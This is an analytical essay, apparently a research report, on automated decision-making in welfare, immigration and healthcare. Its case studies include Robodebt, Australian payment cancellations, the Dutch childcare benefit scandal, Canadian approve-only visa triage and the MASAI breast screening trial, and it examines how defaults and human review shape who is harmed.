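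*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that it had by then raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That is about A$4,300 per person.

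### A law that said "may" and software that cancelled

Holmes had identified removing people from the process as a key factor in Robodebt's harm. In Australia's next failure, officials looked at the cases, but the software still made a decision that the law left to a person's judgment.

Australians on unemployment benefits must meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Private employment companies help most of them look for work and also record their failures to meet these requirements. After about five failures without a valid excuse, and an official assessment that they can meet the requirements, jobseekers enter a "penalty zone". The first failure there costs them one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and they must reapply and go four weeks without benefits.

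Before April 2022, officials had to impose the penalty if they found no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether cancelling was an appropriate response, for instance if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

The software stayed the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two reports, that the system cancelled a jobseeker's payment as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse. No one considered whether to cancel the payment. This happened 985 times, to 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, and the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

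The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, had assumed the amendment would change nothing in practice. Its policy team thought its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood the new wording. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, saw the draft in April 2021 and asked for more detail about the removal of "must". Four days later, DEWR met with the agency and repeated that existing processes would stay the same. The Ombudsman found no record of any further concern.

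Staff at both agencies assumed the automated step was lawful, so later quality checks were unlikely to find the problem. New Zealand's software stopped winter energy payments because it applied the new law exactly, while Australia's was still applying the old one.

In September 2023, outside lawyers working on a separate matter warned DEWR that the cancellations might be unlawful. The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The department was now the one that was unsure, and its default was to keep cancelling. At the average rate of about 36 a month, it would have made about 365 cancellations in those ten months. The Ombudsman held that DEWR knew enough by March to stop and had passed the risk of being wrong on to jobseekers, but did not say that it should have stopped at the first warning.

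The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), shows that First Nations people made up 46% of the people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment services. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty with literacy.

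The same report criticises a default that takes effect earlier. When an employment company reports a failure by someone in the penalty zone, the person's payment stops at once, before Services Australia has asked for an excuse. Between April 2022 and July 2024 the agency investigated 18,170 such failures and rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the jobseeker. In 7% of the rejected cases there had been no failure, for example because the jobseeker had attended on time or had never received proper notice. Many of the other jobseekers were ill or had confused one requirement with another.

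These conversations often brought out facts that were missing from the file. In the third quarter of 2024, Services Australia found 51% of the jobseekers it assessed incapable of meeting their requirements, most often because they disclosed something new. That is a good reason to involve a person, and also to keep paying until the conversation has taken place, because the agency doesn't have the facts it needs before then.

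### The cancellations resume

By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445. DEWR paid when the original decision had overlooked information in the existing records. Others had to supply evidence of their circumstances from up to three years earlier. The Ombudsman considered this unfair because jobseekers had to do the work of correcting the agencies' mistake.

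A much larger group lost payments under a different rule. Jobseekers who miss a requirement usually have five business days to respond before their payment stops. If they get back in touch within the next four weeks, they receive the missed money in full; otherwise, the agency may cancel the payment. The system had been counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days less than they should have had. DEWR paused these cancellations in September 2024 and resumed them on 26 October 2026, after correcting the dates and rewriting the notices, according to its *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*.

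The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says this rule ended more than 80,000 people's payments in a single year before the pause. The unlawful penalty-zone cancellations, which resulted from the missing discretion, averaged about 440 a year. The default for people who do not respond ended roughly 180 times as many payments, though, as with Medicaid's procedural terminations, not all of them were stopped wrongfully.

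The new notices and correct dates should help people who read their messages, but will do less for someone who has lost a phone or is in hospital. Advocates also doubt that the agencies have enough staff to handle extra calls, and a jobseeker may need to reach someone before the four weeks run out.

Cancellations for repeated failures remain on hold until about early 2027. In August 2026 Duggan, the head of DEWR, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that they would resume only with the necessary safeguards, and that the government had committed to human involvement in key decisions. In 2022 Parliament required the department to set out protections for people subject to automated processes. More than four years later, those protections were still a draft when DEWR consulted the public on them in September 2026.

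### The Dutch review that stopped payment

The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in monthly advances and later checks whether the family was entitled to them. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which claims to examine. The model scored each claim based on patterns in earlier claims, and staff manually reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, reviewers received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly.

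The model referred the claims it rated as riskiest to human reviewers, as many guidelines on responsible automation recommend, and did not refuse any claims itself. But the authority suspended a family's benefit when it selected their claim, and the reviewer then asked the parents for evidence. A family that was entitled to the money therefore wrongly lost it as soon as their claim was referred.

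Suppose childcare costs €1,200 a month and the benefit covers €1,000. If the benefit stops during a six-month review, the parents must find another €6,000 or take their child out of care. If one parent stops working to look after the child, the family may lose its entitlement, because the benefit is for working parents. If they fall behind with the childminder, they can no longer show that they paid their share of the bill. The review can therefore cause the ineligibility or missing proof of payment that it is meant to detect.

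Under the rule then in force, if parents could prove only €1,500 of a required €2,000 contribution, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit, perhaps €10,000, instead of an amount in proportion to the missing €500. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years before abandoning it in October 2019. The tax authority also refused payment plans to many parents it labelled as deliberately or grossly at fault.

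The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator in its risk model. Applicants who were not Dutch were more likely to be selected. Families could also be investigated without being selected by the model. A separate anti-fraud team investigated all the customers of some childminding agencies together and stopped their benefits before examining each family's case.

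One such group of families lost its benefits in 2014. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman reported on 232 of these families and found that the tax authority had taken far longer than the law allowed to decide their objections. Compensation for the group began only in December 2019. Early estimates suggested that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused of fraud, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims of the wider scandal. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

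### Whether stopping payments limited losses

Agencies defend suspensions by arguing that money is hard to recover once it has gone to someone not entitled to it. Michigan's 2017 review gives this argument some support, because staff confirmed the fraud finding in just over half of the cases they had reviewed.

The result of the stop-or-continue calculation depends heavily on which cases an agency stops. If 47.5% of the flagged people were entitled to payment, stopping is better as long as a day of wrongful payment does at least 0.9 times as much harm as a day of wrongful stop. If 93% were entitled, stopping is better only if a day of wrongful payment does more than 13 times as much harm. These figures are approximate because someone innocent of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake.

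Holding the first payment on a new claim is easier to defend, particularly if a thief may have filed it in someone else's name. By December 2022, Michigan had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had paid nothing in nearly 80% of them, according to an audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Withholding payment may have prevented large losses during the pandemic. But the figure includes any genuine claimants who were still waiting, so it doesn't show how much of the unpaid money the state saved from fraud.

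The Australian government had to refund the money it collected through Robodebt, so the scheme did not save that money. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the amount recovered at about A$751 million, from some 381,000 people. The government also had to cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

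The unlawful Australian cancellations involved much smaller sums. At 2025 rates, four weeks of the ordinary jobseeker payment was between about A$1,430 and A$1,670, so 985 cancellations would have saved roughly A$1.4 million to A$1.65 million. DEWR had repaid more than half of that by December 2025, not counting the cost of reviewing every case.

The Dutch state offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each and cancelled their public debts. For 40,000 parents, the minimum payments alone come to €1.2 billion. Some suspensions must have stopped real fraud, and these figures do not include the money saved. But an agency that counts suspended payments as savings should subtract what it later repays, as well as the resulting compensation and staff time.

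### What better software could have fixed

Better data would have prevented many of the false alarms in Michigan. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press showed a major fault in how MiDAS imported data, so the system often accused people without all the necessary information. Weekly wage records would also have protected the cook. But the unlawful rules and the defaults would still have caused harm.

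| | Errors in data or models | Unlawful or excessive rules | Harm from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Faulty imports and spread-out wages | Penalties without a chance to respond | Silence counted as fraud |
| Robodebt | Averages used as fortnightly income | Debts raised without a legal basis | Silence left the average in place |
| Australian cancellations | Miscounted deadlines | No use of the discretion to spare someone | Payment stopped before the excuse was heard |
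| Dutch childcare benefit | Unexplained and discriminatory risk scores | Full repayment for a partial shortfall | Payment stopped during review |

Even with perfect wage records, MiDAS would have found a mismatch in the claim of a man who forgot to report one shift. If he never saw the questionnaire, the software would have classified the mismatch as fraud, although wage records can't show whether he meant to deceive anyone.

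In Robodebt, a single practice was both inaccurate and unlawful, so reliable fortnightly figures would have removed most of the false debts, but they would not have justified raising a debt against someone for whom no such figures existed. In the Australian cancellations, even software that judged excuses perfectly would have cancelled payments without anyone considering whether a penalty was appropriate.

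A better Dutch risk model would have helped, but only by changing which families waited for their benefit. If 80% of the families under review were entitled to it, 800 of every 1,000 would wrongly go without it during the review. A model that cut this share to 40% would spare 400 of them, but the other 400 would wait just as long. Continuing payment during the review would have protected all 800, even with the original model.

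Agencies could also ask better questions. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that help staff in Colorado's unemployment office write follow-up questions about a claim. The results were much better than in past cases, and staff rated the system highly. But in a randomised trial, staff who used it did no better or faster work than staff who didn't. Better questions are also little use to people who never receive them, so an agency still has to decide how to interpret a missing reply.

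Involving a human also doesn't guarantee that the payment continues. If DEWR restarts its penalties in 2027 with an official making each decision, a jobseeker in the penalty zone could still lose the payment as soon as a company reports a failure, as Dutch families did when their claims went to review. The Ombudsman recommended reviewing that automatic stop and ideally giving people five days to respond first. DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

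## Canadian visa triage and other systems that automate only approvals

In *approve-only automation*, software may approve a case but only a person may refuse it. Canada's immigration department uses software of this kind to approve part of a visa application, and the software passes applications that don't look routine to an officer. The systems in Michigan and Australia did nearly the reverse. Their software made findings of fraud or cut off payments, and staff often got involved only afterwards.

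### How Canada sorts visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using machine learning to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and extended it to all other countries in January 2022. Officers receive hundreds of thousands of temporary visa applications a year, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. An application goes through these stages:

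1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out complex applications, which leave the automated stream (Bellissimo Law Group describes this step in a submission to Parliament).
2. A model sorts the rest into low, medium and high complexity.
3. If an application is routine, the software approves the applicant's *eligibility*, meaning that the person meets the conditions for the visa, such as having enough money and being likely to leave on time. Some people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years fall into this group.
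4. An officer checks *admissibility*, which covers security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the officer can also overturn the software's approval.
5. Officers assess all other applications in full.

The model is a decision tree, a chain of simple tests that IRCC derives from past applications. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined IRCC's published assessment of the system and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

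IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that officers can assess the eligibility of simple applications 87% faster with the system, which is the main published figure for time saved. This doesn't mean that applicants wait 87% less, because an officer must still check admissibility, and the application may sit in a queue before that check.

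In a few programmes, software can approve the whole application without an officer. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two, the electronic travel authorisation and the emergency travel programme for Ukrainians. In both, software can record that someone is admissible and give final approval.

The ban on automated refusals still applied in February 2026, when IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026) told the immigration minister that none of the department's tools could refuse an application or recommend a refusal. IRCC also trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

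### Why refusals stay with officers

Canadian departments must complete an *algorithmic impact assessment*, a scored questionnaire, for software that makes or supports decisions about people. The score determines an impact level from 1 to 4, and each level requires its own safeguards. The visitor visa system is at level 2, as are the tools described in IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which sort work permit applications from people already in Canada.

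At level 2, the rules allow software to make decisions without direct human involvement, and Canada's immigration act also authorises automated decisions, so reserving refusals for officers seems to be IRCC's own policy. It has a practical advantage, because the level 2 rules require the government to explain denials, but not approvals, in plain language that includes the main factors behind the decision.

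Approve-only automation also limits the harm from the software's uncertainty. If the software fails to recognise a good application, the applicant waits for an officer but isn't refused, while the easy cases leave the queue. In the earlier example of an office that can complete 100 reviews a day and receives 99 cases, the average case takes one working day. If software takes over ten of those cases, the average falls to about 44 minutes. But if managers then cut capacity from 100 reviews to 90, the average returns to one day. So people with complicated cases benefit only if the office keeps most of the staff time it has saved.

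Automating only approvals has a drawback even when the system works. Officers must still review the cases of applicants whom the software rates as almost certainly ineligible, which leaves less time for uncertain cases. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile in most public services, since a person can catch the occasional refusal that only looked obvious.

IRCC goes further and argues in the work permit assessment that the tools cause no negative impacts, because they only approve. It rates their effect on applicants' economic interests as "little to no impact". But the same form describes the stakes of the decisions as very high and names faster decisions as the main benefit to applicants, which implies that a slower decision can harm someone waiting for a work permit.

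The rule on refusals also doesn't address how applicants are treated while they wait. Visitor visa applicants have no visa while their application is pending, however strong their case. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from Canadian immigration forums on Reddit, about 5% of which concerned visitor visas. People wrote about weddings, job offers and parents who hoped to visit. One pregnant woman had applied for her parents to come and support her around the birth, and was considering applying again after a refusal. The posts are not a representative sample, but they show what an assessment can miss if it counts only refusals as harm.

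New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development has a similar rule for Jobseeker Support, its main unemployment benefit, under which staff make the decisions to decline applications. Such a rule does not stop software from suspending existing benefits, as the ministry's software did during its annual checks. An approve-only policy for benefits would also have to reserve suspensions and cancellations for staff.

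### A fast lane for disability claims

The US Social Security Administration gives its software less power than IRCC does. Its Quick Disability Determinations use a predictive model to find new claims that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence should be easy to obtain. The agency has used the model nationally since February 2008 and still updates it to reflect recent applicants, according to its *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*.

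If the model flags a claim, an experienced examiner receives it within one working day. Other claims may wait until staff are free. The examiner applies the same standard to both and can refuse a flagged claim, so the software changes the order of the queue without deciding anything. Koudou and Dely (2022), in *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, compared the two groups for fiscal years 2015 to 2020. These are the figures for 2020:

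| | Flagged claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 148,102 | 1,952,096 |
| Median processing time | 13 days | 100 days |
| Average processing time | 27 days | 113 days |
| Took 31 days or longer | 26% | 94% |

The model seems to flag people for whom a delay would be especially harmful. Among adults who applied in 2015 and eventually won benefits, 32.1% of those it had flagged died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others.

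Giving some claims priority delays the others, but the effect here is small because only about 7% of claims get priority. Claims in 2020 took about 107 days on average. If every claim had taken that long, the priority claims would have taken 80 days longer and the others about six days less. Six days is probably an overestimate of the delay to other claims, because claims with readily available evidence would be quicker to process in any order.

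The model also leaves many seriously ill people in the ordinary queue. It did not flag about 2.08 million of the adult claims from 2015. If a third of those succeeded, then at a death rate of 4.5%, about 31,000 of the successful applicants died within a year, compared with at most 40,000 people in the flagged group. Some of the 31,000 may have become much sicker after applying, or had conditions that were hard to document. Even so, claims that aren't flagged need to be decided in a reasonable time.

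### Wrongful grants that nobody reports

An applicant whom an officer wrongly refuses a visa has a reason to complain, reapply or go to court, but someone who wrongly receives one does not. If software approved the eligibility of 500 applicants a day and was wrong about 2% of them, it would make ten errors a day, or 2,500 over 250 working days. The agency might not notice these errors unless it looked for them.

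IRCC has officers fully review a percentage of the applications that its visitor visa software would approve. At a sampling rate of 5%, officers in this example would review 25 of the 500 each day. After 20 working days, they would have checked 500 applications and found about ten errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. The sampling also deals with the selective feedback problem.

For work permits, IRCC monitors whether officers would approve the same people as the software. This is a good test for unusual or biased rules, but it can miss mistakes that officers and software both make, such as accepting a convincing forged letter from an employer. The electronic travel authorisation needs sampling even more, because no officer sees the applications that software approves outright.

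Approve-only software also gives applicants a strong reason to learn its rules, since anyone who fits them has an easier path. IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, but applicants still try to work them out. Some ask on Reddit how much money to show in a bank account. Das and colleagues warn that this guessing may encourage some people to misrepresent their circumstances, which would give officers more to check and make other applicants wait longer.

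However, secrecy makes errors harder to challenge. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to contest how the software classified them, and that their records contain no simple note of whether it was involved. Applicants in the slower group may not know that a faster one exists.

### The people left in the slow group

Das and colleagues argue that the gains go mainly to people whose applications were already straightforward, while complex cases still face long delays. IRCC says automation frees officers to work on those cases. Das and colleagues infer the unequal benefit from the system's design and from what applicants wrote. They didn't measure waiting times for each group, so their study can't settle the matter. Waiting times for complex applications before and after 2022, adjusted for the number of officers and applications, would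 be much better evidence.

Applicants' nationality and history partly determine who ends up in the slow group, so a neutral rule can make some groups wait more often, as with unequal abstention rates elsewhere. Giving priority to people with a recent approval is sensible, but a first-time visitor, or someone an officer wrongly refused years ago, may wait longer. According to IRCC's equality analysis of a work permit tool for young people, applicants without access to the working holiday category always go to manual review, because agreements between Canada and their countries require it.

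Officers may also come to view the slow group with suspicion. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants qualify for a visa, and the software approves the eligibility of 500 people, 490 of them correctly. Of the 500 applications left for officers, 310 should succeed and 190 should fail. The proportion they ought to refuse has risen from 20% to 38%, although nobody's application has changed. An officer who gets used to refusing more often could start to treat refusal as normal, even though 62% of the people in the pile still qualify. Similarly, IRCC reports that officers approve most of the applications the software sends them for visitor records, which let people extend a stay.

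IRCC has tried two ways of preventing this bias. In the visitor visa system, officers don't see the triage rules or the software's analysis. In the work permit system, they get a spreadsheet with each applicant's triage result, along with training and a manual telling them that the groups do not indicate risk. Hiding the result seems safer than asking officers to ignore it, but an officer who is asked to check eligibility in full can still infer that the software probably hasn't approved it.

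Audits could also help with this, if officers can't tell which files are in the sample. In the example, sending 10% of the software's approvals to the manual pile would raise the share of applicants in that pile who qualify from 62% to 65%. That is a small change, but an officer could no longer be certain that the software had declined to approve a particular file.

Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, a lawyer who has reviewed thousands of refusals, told New Canadian Media that officers tend to look for reasons to refuse once a file is flagged as high-risk. Ziaie Moayyed also cited internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary visa application. Lawyers mostly see cases that went badly, and Ziaie Moayyed had found explicit risk language in only a handful of officers' notes. But if the two-minute figure is right, the promise that a person makes every refusal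 protects applicants less than it appears to.

IRCC also selects applications for extra verification using software that finds patterns in past fraud. A person has to confirm a concern before the department passes it to the officer deciding the case. This tool can't refuse anyone either, but extra verification can make an applicant wait longer.

Human refusals can be badly wrong even without software. Federal figures cited in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani et al., 2024) show that nearly half of food assistance denials in 2022 were incorrect or lacked proper notice. Reserving refusals for people helps only if they have the time and information to decide well.

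### Helping staff instead of deciding cases

An agency can also use software to increase its review capacity and leave every decision to staff. Martin and colleagues at Stanford describe why unemployment offices need this. The offices paid 97% of new claims on time before the pandemic, but less than 60% when applications surged. Agencies then tend to hire large numbers of inexperienced staff, and vendors offer them faster software. While working on their Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues found that vendors' demonstrations focused almost entirely on speed rather than the quality of decisions. Clearing a backlog this way may speed up decisions without making them more accurate.

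The Colorado tool's follow-up questions are for cases where a claimant and an employer give different accounts. For example, a claimant might mention in passing that they quit over safety concerns, and staff must find out whether that reason meets the legal test. The exchange of questions and answers can take weeks. Many staff keep their own questions in spreadsheets and copy them into each case.

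The researchers trained two small language models on past claims handled by experienced staff. One suggested topics to ask about, and the other drafted questions that staff could edit. The team ran a randomised trial with eight adjudicators, the officials who decide claims, using 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator alternated weeks with and without the tool. The team assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. The adjudicators produced 788 drafts, and six senior staff compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

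The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if real, it would save only about 67 minutes over 1,000 drafts. The assisted questionnaires averaged 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, but reviewers did not clearly prefer them. Adjudicators edited most of the drafts, which used up the time they had saved on writing.

The tool would have looked like a success if the evaluation had not also tested adjudicators working without it. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones the office had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, or tried harder because they were in a trial.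 They also had no backlog to hurry them and could see the relevant information in one place, so better working conditions may explain some of the improvement.

The tool seemed to help two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts, and the gap between their work and their colleagues' disappeared. Two people are too few to establish a benefit, but the result fits the idea that such a tool is most useful to new staff during a surge. More capable models might need less editing than the small ones in this trial.

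Because the claims were old, nobody had to answer the new questions. The trial therefore couldn't show whether better questions would lead to fewer rounds of letters, earlier payments or fewer appeals. Magesh and colleagues suggest using the model to point out missing information while people are still filling in the application form. That might save more time than drafting questions faster, because staff would have fewer to send and claimants would wait less for them.

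## Triage in emergency care, breast screening and child protection

The Social Security Administration's model for disability claims changes only the order in which examiners read them. *Triage*, which means ranking people by how urgently they need attention, also sets an order, and in an emergency department a low place in the queue can be dangerous. If software declines to rank a patient, the patient still has a place in the queue. When the display puts unranked patients at the bottom, declining to rank someone has the same effect as ranking them least urgent. The display could instead place unranked patients by arrival time.

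*Under-triage* means ranking a case as less urgent than it is, and *over-triage* means ranking it as more urgent than it is. An under-triaged patient waits too long. Over-triage doesn't harm the patient, but it makes other people wait, so designers can't make triage safe by having the software treat every doubtful case as urgent.

### When every doubtful patient is urgent

Imagine 20 patients waiting in an emergency department where doctors start on a new patient every six minutes. Four are clearly urgent and ten clearly aren't. The software is unsure about the other six, one of whom is in fact urgent. Doctors take patients of the same rank in order of arrival, which has nothing to do with how ill they are. These are the average waits:

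| Rank of the six uncertain patients | The four clearly urgent patients | The urgent patient among the six |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| In between | 9 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Not urgent | 9 minutes | 69 minutes |
| Unranked, at the bottom of the list | 9 minutes | 99 minutes |

If the department ranks all six patients as urgent instead of giving them the middle rank, doctors reach any urgent patient among them 12 minutes sooner. But each of the four clearly urgent patients waits 18 minutes longer, or 72 minutes in total. The middle rank gives urgent patients a shorter total wait unless all six turn out to be urgent, in which case the total is the same either way.

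Adding up minutes treats every minute as equally harmful, which is often wrong. If one of the six may be having a stroke, 12 minutes could matter more to that patient than 18 minutes to someone with a badly broken leg. Having a nurse recheck the six in the first few minutes would probably do more good than either ranking, because she could find the urgent patient and leave the other five where they are.

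### What long waits do to patients

In *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (2022), Jones, Moulton and colleagues studied everyone admitted to hospital through a major emergency department in England between April 2016 and March 2018, about 5.2 million people. They compared deaths within 30 days of admission with the number a statistical model predicted from age, sex, deprivation, other illnesses, earlier hospital visits, the hour and month of arrival, and how crowded the department was.

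Mortality rose steadily with time spent in the emergency department, from five hours after arrival up to 12 hours, when accurate records stopped. The largest increase in the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 8%, among patients who had waited more than six to eight hours. The researchers estimate one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward is delayed beyond six to eight hours. A department with ten such patients a day would have about 45 extra deaths a year, if the delay caused all of them.

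It is uncertain whether long waits caused the extra deaths, because the model had no measure of how ill patients were when they arrived. This could bias the result in either direction. Staff rush some of the sickest people to a ward, which makes short stays look dangerous, while patients with several problems take longer to diagnose, which makes long stays look dangerous. The figure of 82 also probably reflects a group whose risk was already above average, since an 8% increase on the overall death rate of 8.7% would be one extra death per 144 patients. Moulton acknowledged in *Long waits raise risk of death for admitted patients* that cause and effect are very difficult to prove here, but still saw good reasons to keep stays below five or six hours.

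Studies of particular patient groups have found different links between delay and mortality. In *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, patients who reached intensive care within four hours died more often than those who took longer, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* followed 6,170 older people and linked transfer after more than four hours to 44% higher mortality at 30 days. The delayed patients had more other illnesses and did worse on a test of memory and orientation. The researchers adjusted for both, but frailty is hard to measure fully.

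Long stays in the emergency department probably kill some patients. Cameron, Wood and Howlett (2026), writing for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, draw on the English study and on NHS figures for January 2026. They reject the excuse that keeping admitted patients there must be safe because every hospital does it. But these studies measure the time until a patient gets a bed on a ward, and better triage software can't supply beds. The studies also don't show how many people die because somebody ranked them too low.

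### Reordering a radiologist's worklist

Some hospitals use software to check scans for a time-sensitive problem, such as bleeding in the brain, and move the suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration, calculates average waits with and without such software, varying the software's accuracy, the number of radiologists, their reading speed and the rate at which scans arrive. The software saves more time in a busy, short-staffed department, because a quiet one has hardly any queue.

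A simple version of the calculation also shows which scans wait longer so that others can be read sooner. In it, one radiologist takes ten minutes per scan on average and always finishes a scan before starting the next.

| Share of the radiologist's time in use | Scans flagged | Wait without software | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
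| 90% | 10% | 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 99 minutes |
| 90% | 50% | 90 minutes | 16 minutes | 164 minutes |

The average wait across all scans stays at 90 minutes in both busy cases, because the software doesn't do any of the radiologist's reading. With 10% flagged, one patient in ten waits 80 minutes less and the other nine each wait about nine minutes longer, which is an excellent trade if the flagged scans are the urgent ones.

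An urgent scan that the software misses goes to the back of the list with the routine ones, so that patient is worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software. Flagging more scans reduces the number of such patients but makes each of them wait longer. Suppose the software catches 90% of urgent scans when it flags a tenth of the list, and 98% when it flags half. The average wait for an urgent scan is about 19 minutes at both settings, so a hospital that reports only averages would see no difference. But the 10% of urgent scans missed at the first setting wait 99 minutes, and the 2% missed at the second wait 164.

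Hospitals increasingly run several of these tools at once. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates a single reading queue in which different tools look for different diseases. In some conditions, waits fall for patients with a disease that one of the tools detects, while patients with an equally urgent disease that no tool looks for must wait behind everyone the tools have flagged. A new tool can look beneficial when a hospital tests it alone, even if it moves these patients further back in the queue, so hospitals have good reason to simulate the whole queue before adding another tool.

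Both studies model queues, so they can't show whether patients recover better. Recovery also depends on whether a doctor acts on the scan as soon as the radiologist has read it.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists are scarce in many countries, so the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could choose which women need the second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how it worked in the half of the trial that used AI:

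1. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its settings put roughly a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. From a score of 8 upwards, the software also marks suspicious areas. The radiologist reads the images without the marks first, then switches them on.
4. If an examination is in the riskiest 1%, the radiologist calls the woman back for further tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
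5. Radiologists make every decision, and can take a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decide together.

A high score works like a deferral, because it brings in another person. This design differs from the benefit systems in how it treats everybody else. A radiologist still looks at the mammogram of a woman with the lowest score, so if the software makes an error, she loses a second opinion but still gets the service.

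The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, so two readers assessed each one, as is standard. This fallback added at most 342 readings to a total of 61,248. But if the software had failed for every examination, the clinics would have needed nearly twice as many readings, and a programme that had already cut its staff to match the new workload could not have provided them.

The trial enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The table combines the 2025 results with the final ones from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (January 2026).

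| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have breast cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists therefore did 44% less reading and found 76 more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers had first checked safety partway through, after about 80,000 women had taken part. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, screening had by then found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without.

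The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers that appear between screenings, because these include cancers that readers missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial is therefore good evidence that dropping the second reader for most women did no great harm, but much weaker evidence that it prevented any of these cancers.

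The two groups differed by 76 cancers at screening but by only about 11 between screenings. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused illness. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Earlier treatment may well help those women, but the trial has not shown that fewer of them die.

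The workload was also easy to predict. If a different clinic's machines or patients put 20% of women in the top group instead of 10%, readings per woman would rise from about 1.1 to 1.2, an increase of 9%. A forecasting error of a similar size in New Zealand more than doubled the number of benefit reviews that staff had to handle, because the software there was supposed to settle most cases without staff.

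Other programmes may not match these results. The trial took place in one part of Sweden, with one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience in screening. The radiologists could see the software's score while they read. Someone who has read thousands of mammograms without a score may examine one scored 2 as carefully as any other, but a radiologist who trains with the software may not. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. One found that AI could replace one of the two readers without reducing detection. The other, in Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review advises against averaging the three results because the studies tested different uses of the software.

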